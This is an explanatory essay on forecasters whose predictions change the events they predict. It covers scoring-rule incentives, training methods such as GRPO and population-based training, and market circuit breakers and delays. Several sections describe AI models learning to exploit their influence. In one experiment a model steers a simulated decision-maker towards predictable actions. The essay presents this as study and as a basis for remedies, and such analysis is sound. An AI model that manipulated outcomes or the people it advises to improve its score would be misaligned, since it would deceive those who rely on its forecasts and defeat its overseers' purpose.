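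In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if a behaviour would improve the learner's performance. It is *revealed* if the learner, given enough capacity and experience, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and *hidden* if not. It is *pursued* if the learner behaves that way. A revealed incentive may go unpursued because the learner has too little capacity or training.

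### When influence improves a score

Many developers train AI forecasters with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If *f(p)* is again the probability of the event after the forecaster publishes *p*, then

expected Brier score = (*p* − *f(p)*)² + *f(p)*(1 − *f(p)*)

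The first term is the forecaster's error. The second is the unpredictability of the event, which is greatest when its probability is 50%. An ordinary forecaster can reduce only the first term, but one who influences the event can reduce both.

Suppose (with invented numbers) that publishing *p* makes the probability of an event 35% plus half of *p*. The only correct forecast is 70%, which has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Publishing 100% makes the event 85% likely and has an expected score of 0.15, so a false forecast scores better than the correct one. Hudson (2024) points out in *Joint Scoring Rules* that the same problem arises with other scoring rules. Every rule that rewards honesty when forecasts have no influence also gives better expected scores when events are closer to certain.

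The incentive can also favour the person the forecast describes. In the loan example, a forecast of 0.19 leads to an 18% risk of default and an expected score of 0.148, while a forecast of 0.21 leads to a 25% risk and a score of 0.189. A forecaster that used its influence to lower its score would therefore get the applicant the cheaper loan. But if the higher rate raised the risk from 60% to 80%, correct forecasts would score 0.24 and 0.16, and the forecaster would have an incentive to make default more likely.

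A forecaster's influence on people can improve its accuracy even if nobody retrains it. In an experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people faced the same choice in five rounds and saw after each one what an AI had predicted. The AI's prediction method stayed fixed, but people changed their behaviour, and the AI's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2%.

### The 2020 experiments

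Krueger and colleagues' first test includes a simple machine consumer, a rule that responds automatically to the learner's predictions. At each step, the learner predicts two random numbers. The second always varies around zero with a variance of 1. The first varies around zero when a hidden switch is on, and is exactly zero when the switch is off. The rule turns the switch off for the next step if the learner's second prediction is above 0.5, and on otherwise.

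The learner is meant to predict zero for both numbers. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error but removes the variance of the first number at the next step. If that variance is also 1, the total expected error falls from 2 per step to about 1.25. The learner therefore has an incentive to influence the first number, although the researchers wanted it to ignore that incentive.

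With *gradient descent*, the standard training method, the learner repeatedly adjusts its predictions to reduce the error it has just made. The adjustment doesn't account for the next step, so it pulls the second prediction towards zero. Learners trained this way almost never exploited the switch.

*Population-based training* adds competition by training many learners at once and regularly replacing the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. If one learner's second prediction happens to drift above 0.5, its next task is easier, so it is more likely to score well and be copied. With the same problem and measure of error as before, large populations often failed the test, and they failed more often when replacements were more frequent.

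In a second test, a learner repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its score by half a point in the current round and raised it by a full point in the next. The learner was set to maximize only its score in the current round, but population-based training again often produced cooperation.

*Q-learning*, a method that estimates the average reward for each action, also cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. No learners competed with each other, but the researchers had to choose particular starting conditions to get this result. The learner tended to repeat its last move, so it usually cooperated just after it had already cooperated, when rewards were higher. It therefore attributed to the current move some of the reward produced by the previous one. A forecaster that publishes similar forecasts day after day could make the same mistake.

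Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy, *context swapping*, which rotates the learners among separate copies of the task, so when one learner makes the next step easier, another gets the benefit. Context swapping brought failures in both tests close to the level of ordinary training, except with small populations and frequent replacement, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

Context swapping did not noticeably reduce how much a simulated news recommender changed its users. In the simulation, seeing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked the recommendations came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed the users faster. Among equally accurate recommenders, it caused extra change only above 60% accuracy, which suggests that weaker learners couldn't exploit the effect. The researchers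 thought context swapping was unsuitable because the simulated groups of users became less alike, so a recommender that suited one group didn't suit the next. Real lenders' customers differ in this way from the start.

These experiments used very small models and responses the researchers had built in. They show that a change in training method can reveal an incentive, but not how often this happens in practice. Nobody seems to have published a replication with a language model as the forecaster. Hudson's later experiment, described below, also used a toy problem.

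### Which kinds of training reward influence

The table compares five ways to train or choose a forecaster.

| Method | Can a forecast affect its own reward? | Can the method pick up the effect? |
|---|---|---|
| Training on fixed historical data | No, because the outcome came first | No |
| Repeated retraining on outcomes the model affected | Not in the current round, but it affects the data for the next | Usually not, because each round treats its data as fixed |
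| Online learning, with an update after each outcome | Yes, if someone acts on the forecast | Plain gradient descent leaves it out, but some other methods include it |
| Reinforcement learning on live questions | Yes, if someone acts before the outcome is known | Yes, if the forecasts vary enough |
| Selection among deployed models | Yes, through the model's record in use | Yes, especially if each model has its own users |

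The difference between retraining and reinforcement learning shows up in how the expected Brier score changes as the forecast rises:

rate of change = 2(*p* − *f(p)*) + *f′(p)*(1 − 2*p*)

Here *f′(p)* is how much the event's probability rises for each unit added to the forecast. Ordinary retraining uses only the first term, because it treats past outcomes as given. In the invented example, the model starts with a forecast of 50%, and the event happens 60% of the time. Retraining moves the forecast to 60%, then 65%, then 67.5%, and eventually to 70%, where the first term is zero. The second term is still −0.2, so a slightly higher forecast would score better, but retraining doesn't raise the forecast any further.

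Kehrenberg and colleagues call the model at 70% *performatively stable*, meaning it is the best model for the data it produces. A *performatively optimal* model has the lowest error of all models when each is tested on the data it produces. In this example, that model publishes 100%. Finding it generally requires exploring how the world would respond to many other models.

Retraining can also keep a forecaster at the worse of two correct forecasts. Under the collateral clause described earlier, the records of a forecaster that publishes 11% show no forecasting error, although switching to 6% would improve its expected score from 0.098 to 0.056.

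In *reinforcement learning*, the model tries different outputs, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely. The method needs no information about why a reward was high. If publishing 80% instead of 70% made the event more likely, the reward would reflect that effect, and training could move the forecast towards 100%. The method can also pick up the effect of a trigger, where *f′(p)* is zero everywhere except at the jump.

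Many current AI forecasters use a version called *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. This comparison can hide the incentive to make the event more predictable. Suppose a model produces three forecasts of 70% and one of 80%, and its developer publishes one of the four at random. If the developer publishes the 80% forecast, the event becomes 75% likely, and all four forecasts have an expected score of 0.19 (lower is better). If the developer publishes a 70% forecast, the 80% forecast has an expected score of 0.22 and the others 0.21. The higher forecast never gains an advantage, because a more predictable event improves every score in the group.

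A trigger can remove this protection. In an invented example, a program acts on any forecast of 70% or more, which raises the event's probability from 70% to 95%. The model produces three forecasts of 69% and one of 71%. If the developer publishes the 71% forecast, it scores 0.105 and the others score 0.115, where lower is better. If the developer publishes one of the others, all four score 0.210. Crossing the threshold therefore improves a forecast's relative score on average, even though forecasts are compared only within the group. A program that acts at a threshold could thus reveal an incentive that a gradual response would hide.

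Selection can reward influence even if no model learns from live events. Suppose a company trains ten versions on historical data, gives each to a different group of customers and keeps the one with the best record. The winner may be the version whose forecasts made its customers more predictable. If all ten instead forecast the same public event, making that event more predictable helps them all, much as in GRPO.

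### Search and generalisation

A model could exploit the effects of its forecasts even if its developer did not train it on those effects. Hudson lists four ways this could happen, including selection.

A model might also use its effect through search, by comparing several possible forecasts, working out the expected score for each and publishing the best. In the invented example, it would find that 100% scores better than 70%. Its developers might have designed it to search this way, or it might have learned to do so in training. Training on fixed historical data would not prevent this if the model could work out how readers would respond.

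The third route is generalisation from training to deployment. On historical questions, a model that aims to report the true probability behaves the same as one that aims for a good score, because forecasts can't change past outcomes. Once people and programs act on the model's forecasts, the two aims can lead to different answers, so developers can't tell from good results on historical questions which aim the model has learned. The fourth route is that developers may build powerful models by some method other than gradient-based training.

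Hudson's experiment deliberately included the effect of the forecast in the gradient and did not test search or generalisation. A model predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker tended to choose actions with good predicted results. Training improved the model's accuracy for the chosen action, but its accuracy across all eight actions rose early and then fell sharply. The model had learned to steer the decision-maker towards actions with predictable results. The decision-maker's results stopped improving earlier and at a lower level than under the remedies Hudson tested.

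One remedy was to leave the prediction's effect on the decision out of the gradient. Another was *zero-sum training*, in which two predictors compete and each one's gain is the other's loss, so an outcome that is easier to predict helps neither. Both remedies reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. Zero-sum training reduced manipulation faster and further than the first remedy when the two predictions differed, and worked about as well when they were identical. The experiment shows that a model can learn to exploit an incentive its training exposes, but not that ordinary forecasters are likely to discover one.

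### How developers train current AI forecasters

Most published language-model forecasters from 2025 and 2026 learned from questions that already had answers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 110,000 events. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) used about 50,000 questions, plus 2,000 from the forecasting site Metaculus, and rewarded a mix of correct answers and good Brier scores.

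Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* describes how the forecasting company Mantic trained an open model on about 10,000 questions from August 2024 to December 2025. The events came after the model's original training data ended, but Mantic already knew the outcomes. It collected the background research for each question before training began. On a scale where always guessing 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100, the model improved from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison. Thinking Machines' *Forecasting with RL*, a guide for developers, similarly uses historical snapshots of prediction markets.

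Having the model do its own research doesn't let its forecasts affect outcomes either. In *Do Your Own Research*, Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026) trained a model to search the web for evidence on more than 2,100 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Filters limited the model to information published before each question's cut-off date, and the market had already settled every question.

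Some of these rewards could have different effects on live questions. *AlphaBet* (2026) adds up a model's scores for successive forecasts of the same event. This is harmless with historical questions, but if people acted on the forecasts, an early forecast that made the event more certain could improve every later score. A model's behaviour is also hard to predict from its scoring rule alone. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) trained models with five rules that all reward honest forecasts, and the resulting forecasters had different strengths.

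### Training on live events

A few systems do train on forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. In Han, Zhang and colleagues' *FutureWorld* (2026), software gives a model about 500 questions at 8 pm each day, whose answers are due the next day. The model searches the web and makes four forecasts for each question. At 8:30 pm the next day, the software looks up the outcomes, calculates the Brier scores and updates the model with GRPO. Three small models generally became more accurate and better calibrated over eight days of training.

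Over five days of observation, an average of 36% of the questions had no available answer when the software checked, so it discarded them. The models therefore learned mainly from events with quick, easily found results. A similar system that published its forecasts would learn best about its effects on such events, and trading programs can respond in much less than a day.

*FutureWorld* had most of what a model would need to learn to use its influence: live events, varied forecasts and rewards based on outcomes. But the forecasts apparently had no readers, since the models could take no action except searching, and Han and colleagues describe no step that published the forecasts. Some questions also concerned outcomes that a forecast could not influence, such as whether the next day's high in Dallas would be 84 to 85°F. If a company published a similar model's forecasts of share prices and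 kept training it on the results, the forecasts could affect the prices and therefore the model's rewards.

*Evolving with Open Worlds* (2026) also rewards its forecaster only after the real outcome is known. The reward depends on whether the outcome the model considered most likely came true, so here too the model could increase its reward by influencing events if anyone acted on its forecasts. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) instead rewards the quality of the model's research and reasoning whatever the outcome, so influencing the event can't improve the reward. However, a model might learn to satisfy the graders without becoming a better forecaster.

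No published study appears to have found a language-model forecaster exploiting its influence on events. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, warns that published forecasts can affect markets but says that existing evaluations don't yet establish such effects. The lack of such findings is only weak evidence that models would ignore the incentive, because most of them trained on settled questions and *FutureWorld* didn't test for influence. People do pursue similar incentives, as the traders in *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* did.

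A developer could test a language model without affecting real events by writing a program that reads the model's forecasts and changes the chance of a simulated event according to a known rule. Training one copy of the model with this program and another without it would show whether the first copy learned to publish forecasts that exploit the rule. Adding a threshold to the rule would show whether triggers make the incentive easier to learn.

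*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to prevent a forecaster from learning to use the effects of its forecasts. Under *consequence-invariant* training, a model learns only from a fixed dataset and prior assumptions. Its published answers never generate new training signals, and developers never choose later models by what happened after they deployed earlier ones. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, such training is unlikely to produce a model that causes serious harm by coordinating its errors. They have not yet built a complete system.

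The ban on selection may be the hardest part to follow, since companies usually keep the models that perform best for customers. The method also doesn't stop forecasts from having effects, so an honest forecaster may still have to choose between two correct forecasts.

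## What delays, halts and human review change

Developers can try to train forecasters that ignore their own influence, but the people who write the contracts and programs can also slow the response, smooth it out, make it less certain or make it smaller. Each change has a drawback, usually the loss of some of the protection that a prompt response gives.

### Pauses in share trading

Stock markets have the longest experience with deliberate delay. A *circuit breaker* is a rule that stops trading after a large price movement. For individual American shares, the main one is the limit-up limit-down rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved in 2012. The website of the LULD Plan explains the steps:

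1. Software averages a share's trading prices over the past five minutes to get a reference price. It replaces the old reference price only if the new one differs by at least 1%.
2. It sets a band around the reference price, usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for others. Nobody may trade outside the band.
3. If the lowest price at which anyone will sell drops to the bottom of the band, traders have 15 seconds to fill or cancel the orders at that price. The same applies in reverse at the top.
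4. If they don't, the exchange that lists the share pauses trading for five minutes, and may add another five.

A $25 share therefore can't suddenly trade below $23.75. But the reference price follows the market, so the rule limits the speed of a fall rather than its size. A share that lost 0.5% every minute would lose about a quarter of its value in an hour without triggering a pause. The rule would have interrupted United's three-minute collapse in 2008.

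The rule had its hardest test on 24 August 2015, when American shares opened sharply lower after a sell-off in Asia. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* reports 1,278 halts that day. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24* reports that more than 80% involved exchange-traded products, such as index funds that trade like shares. Dealers price such a fund from the shares it holds, so halts in some of those shares can make the fund harder to price.

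The consulting firm Cornerstone Research examined 462 exchange-traded funds for the SEC's *Cornerstone Analysis of Trading and Market Quality Metrics on August 24, 2015* (2017). Ninety of them had at least one halt, and one had 11. Three of the funds tracked the S&P 500. Two of these had no extreme price deviations, and the gap between their buying and selling prices was about six times its usual size. The third, which the rule halted twice, strayed far from the index, and between the halts its gap was more than 250 times the average. This doesn't prove that the halts caused these problems, because a fund's price has to move sharply before the rule halts it.

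The Investment Company Institute (ICI), which represents fund companies, noted that the exchanges had no common procedure for restarting trading after a pause and thought this might have added to the volatility. According to the Federal Register's *Joint Industry Plan Notice of Filing and Immediate Effectiveness* (2017), a later amendment made each pause last until the share's main exchange had reopened trading in it.

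A separate circuit breaker covers the whole American market. It pauses trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous close, does so again at 13%, and closes the market for the day at 20%. It didn't trigger on 24 August, although the largest S&P 500 fund fell 7.8%. Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reproduces SEC staff's explanation that the index uses prices from each share's main exchange, and the New York Stock Exchange opened many shares late because part of its process was manual. Until those shares opened, the index used their Friday prices, so it showed a fall of only 5.2%.

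### The rush to sell before a halt

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016, with a 15-minute halt after a 5% move in the CSI 300 share index and closure for the day after 7%. On 4 January, the rule's first trading day, the index fell 5%, and once trading resumed it took seven minutes to reach 7%. The index crossed both thresholds again on 7 January, and that day's session lasted about half an hour. The regulator suspended the rule the same day. Its spokesman, quoted in Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016), said the rule wasn't the main cause of the slump but had done more harm than good.

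The rule may have encouraged people to sell before a halt prevented them from doing so. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) shows how this could happen even among rational investors. In its model, optimistic investors borrow from pessimistic ones to buy more shares. If the market closes, the optimists can't sell when bad news arrives and might be unable to repay. They therefore have to clear their debts before it closes by selling to the pessimists at a price the pessimists will accept. Because everyone can foresee this, the optimists start selling as the price approaches the threshold. Their selling lowers the price further and makes a halt more likely, which economists call the *magnet effect*.

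In the model, the circuit breaker prevents some of the largest daily price swings but makes medium-sized ones more common. It also makes prices reach its threshold more often than records from before the rule existed would suggest, so a regulator who relied on those records might set the threshold too tight. The model can't show whether circuit breakers are worthwhile overall, because its market has no panics or technical failures for a halt to remedy.

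The published version, *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), also tested the theory. The test used trades in E-mini futures from 2013 to 2020, according to Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. As the market moved closer to a threshold, prices swung more, further falls became more likely and trading increased. This fits the theory, but the market gets close to a 7% fall only when the news is very bad, and such news would make prices swing even without a circuit breaker.

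Other evidence is against a magnet effect, in which traders rush to trade before a halt. Clapham (2018), in *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers*, studied 3,271 short halts on two European trading venues and found that trading slowed as a halt approached. A study by the exchanges' trade body, WFE, found that traders also held back before the four American market-wide halts of March 2020. The MWCB Working Group's *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), by American exchanges with advice from trading firms, found no magnet effect either. It noted that the market fell further after each halt at 7% but never reached 13%. That is weak evidence about how traders behaved before the 7% halts, one of which came a second after the market opened, leaving hardly any time to rush.

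The length of the closure may explain much of the disagreement. Being unable to sell for a few minutes is a small risk, but China's second threshold was only two percentage points below the first and closed the market until the next day. America's market also closed for the day on 27 October 1997, when it reached a second threshold 24 minutes after reopening from a half-hour halt. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) found a magnet effect in China that grew as the market-wide threshold approached, but only for a small group of shares.

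Halts can also distort the response to economic statistics. Winkelmann and Yao (2026), in *Breaking news*, studied releases that moved E-mini prices fast enough to trigger a halt. Prices mostly overshot the level the news justified. Hu and colleagues found no such overshooting after ordinary surveys.

### What a delay can correct

Much shorter delays have a different purpose. The American exchange IEX uses a *speed bump* that delays incoming orders by 350 millionths of a second. The delay gives dealers' programs time to update their prices before a faster program can trade at the old ones, but it is too short for a person to check a headline.

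Waiting for a second source gives more protection if the sources are independent. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two news services each carry a false report on 1% of days. If they err independently, they would carry the same false report on at most 0.01% of days. If, half the time, the second copies the first, the figure rises to about 0.5%. Reuters' report of the tariff rumour would have added little protection, because it relied on CNBC.

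A delay helps most when the problem will go away by itself. *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges* (2023) simulated a market in which traders placed mistaken orders for a fixed period. A halt reduced the damage because part of that period passed while the market was closed. By contrast, a trading desk that had exceeded its VaR limit would still have to sell when the market reopened.

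A delay also cannot remove a loss that is already certain. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* (2026) considers contracts that let traders make leveraged bets on a prediction market's odds. Halting trading before the result prevents last-minute trades and forced sales, but anyone still holding the losing side loses just as much and may still owe more than they can pay.

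### Gradual responses, averages and two thresholds

A gradual response avoids the sudden jump at a threshold, but it doesn't necessarily reduce a forecaster's total effect. Suppose a biased model scores every loan applicant 0.02 too high, and the scores are spread evenly from 0.10 to 0.30. With the 0.20 cut-off, the error pushes a tenth of applicants over the line, and their risk of default rises by the full seven points. If the bank instead raises its interest rate evenly over that range, the error raises every applicant's risk by 0.7 points, which leads to the same number of extra defaults.

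The gradual rule still protects people from very large effects of very small errors, and it gives them less reason to dispute a hundredth of a point. But it protects them less in serious cases, as in the earlier example where the owners added capital gradually.

Averaging over time protects against brief errors. Suppose a clause requires collateral when the average of the last 30 daily default estimates reaches 8%, and the estimates have been steady at 4%. A single mistaken estimate of 14% raises the average to only 4.3%, which doesn't trigger the clause. But if the risk really jumps to 14%, the average takes 12 days to reach 8%. Meanwhile, everyone can watch it climb, and lenders who are free to leave may do so early, as AIG's securities borrowers did.

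Another remedy is to use one threshold to start a response and a lower one to end it. This stops the response from switching on and off when the forecast hovers around a single value. It can also make a correct forecast possible where a single threshold rules one out. Under the capital trigger, a forecast of 8% or more cut the risk of default from 12% to 3%. Suppose the owners can withdraw their new capital only if the forecast drops below 2%. The first forecast still has to be wrong, because publishing 12% brings the risk down to 3%. But the forecaster can then publish 3%, which is correct because the capital stays in the company.

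With the collateral clause, the same design makes the effects of a mistaken forecast last longer. If the company must post cash at a forecast of 8% and gets it back only below 5%, one mistaken forecast of 8% raises the risk from 6% to 11% and keeps it there. A corrected forecast of 6% doesn't return the cash, and 6% is no longer correct. The rule is also harder to follow, because whether the company keeps its cash at a forecast of 6% depends on earlier forecasts.

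### Human review and random responses

A human reviewer can catch a mistake if they know something the forecaster doesn't. For example, anyone who checked the share price in the old United article could have stopped the story. Review is less useful when every reviewer has the same reason to act, as AIG's banks did in September 2008. Reviewers may also have little effect because they rarely disagree with the score or never look at it.

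A rule can also respond at random. Suppose the chance that the owners must add capital rises evenly from zero at a forecast default risk of 6% to certainty at 10%. A forecast of about 7.8% is then correct on average, because 46% of such companies receive capital and have a 3% risk of default, while the rest have a 12% risk. One objection is that the rule treats identical cases differently, which may be tolerable for a small interest charge but much less so for medical care.

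Randomness makes a forecaster's influence harder for the forecaster to detect but easier for an auditor to measure. Suppose a bank tosses a coin to decide whether to act on each high forecast. The forecaster can't tell whether any single forecast had an effect, and it needs about four times as many cases to detect its influence as it would if the bank always acted. An auditor with a record of the tosses needs no extra cases, because they can compare the cases where the bank acted with those where it didn't.

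This advantage depends on keeping the record away from the forecaster and out of its training data. Even then, the randomness only slows learning. Half of the effect remains on average, so a forecaster trained by a method that rewards influence could still learn it from enough cases. Human review helps an auditor much less, because reviewers make exceptions for reasons that also affect the outcome.

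### Fewer contracts tied to one forecaster

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to reduce the effect of credit ratings by removing them from rules. In October 2010 the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from major economies, published principles for ending "mechanistic" reliance on ratings. It wanted authorities to remove ratings from laws and regulations where they could find suitable alternatives, and it wanted banks and investors to assess borrowers themselves. Under one principle, firms should not use rating changes as automatic triggers for large, sudden collateral calls like those in AIG's contracts.

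Section 939A of the Dodd-Frank Act, the American financial reform law of 2010, required federal agencies to remove credit ratings from their regulations and use other standards of creditworthiness instead. It did not restrict private contracts, so lenders could still tie interest rates to ratings. Private investors seem to have changed their use of ratings little. The economists Baghai, Becker and Pitschner examined the rules that investors set for bond fund managers and found no decline in the use of ratings after the financial crisis.

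Removing a rating usually means replacing it with another forecast. In 2009, American insurance regulators stopped using ratings to decide how much capital insurers needed for certain mortgage securities. They hired the investment firm PIMCO, and later BlackRock as well, to estimate the losses instead. This reduced the regulators' dependence on rating agencies, but it meant that one firm's estimates affected a whole industry. Becker, Opp and Saidi found that the new system almost eliminated the capital requirement for these securities, and that insurers became less likely to sell the poorly rated ones.

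Using several forecasters can reduce the effect of each. If a loan's interest rate follows the middle of three ratings, no single agency can push the rate beyond the range set by the other two. This works only if the forecasters are independent, and three services that run on the same AI model would be little better than one. Even an accurate shared measure may not make the contracts safe. *Resolution-Aware Perpetual Futures on Binary Prediction Markets* points out that combining several prices gives a more robust index but doesn't ensure that traders can pay what they owe.

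### When fixed rules do better than discretion

The case for automatic rules is that they are prompt, predictable and hard to influence through lobbying. After the crash of October 1987, when American shares lost more than a fifth of their value in a day, a presidential commission argued for agreeing on trading halts in advance. It warned that markets would otherwise depend on the "unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure" (quoted by the MWCB Working Group).

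Leaving the decision to officials has worked less well where acting is unpopular and waiting is easy. In the 1980s, American regulators let many insolvent savings banks stay open, and some of them gambled with insured deposits and lost far more. Congress responded in 1991 with a law that requires regulators to take set steps as a bank's capital falls. Without such an obligation, officials can ignore a warning, as Presidents have mostly done with the Medicare funding warnings. In Bangladesh, flood aid arrived months sooner when the UN had agreed the rule and the projects in advance.

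People are slower even when they have no decision to make. In March 2020, the futures exchange CME halted trading by hand after hearing about each market-wide halt on a conference call. It took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 contracts in the meantime. The delay probably did little harm, since traders can exchange more than half that many in one busy second.

One problem with fixed rules is that they go out of date. The first American market-wide threshold, set in 1988, was a 250-point fall in the Dow Jones index, which was then 12%. By October 1997, the threshold was 350 points, but the index had risen so much that this was only 4.5%. Trading halted that month when, according to SEC staff, there was little sign that a halt was needed. The exchanges switched to percentages the following year.

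A rule triggered by price may also halt orderly trading. Chen told Vereckey that the market showed no obvious signs of malfunction before the March 2020 halts and would probably have been fine without them. He would prefer regulators to look for direct evidence of disorderly trading rather than rely on price alone. Someone would then have to recognise disorder within minutes, and traders would have to guess what that person would decide. The limit-up limit-down rule allows limited discretion of this kind, because a share's main exchange may call a pause that the rule doesn't require if the share is trading abnormally near the edge of its band.

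Fixed rules mostly redirect lobbying. A company can't negotiate away an interest increase that a downgrade triggers automatically, but it can lobby the rating agency against the downgrade. Agencies were slower to make downgrades that would cost their clients money. Companies also reworded their reports once they knew which words were counted by the programs that analyzed them.

One compromise is to let the rule take a reversible step and leave the final decision to people. Trading pauses work this way, since a pause delays a sale without cancelling it. A collateral clause could similarly send the cash to a neutral account until the two sides agreed on the amount. But the company posting it still couldn't spend that cash, so this would not have kept AIG from running out of money.
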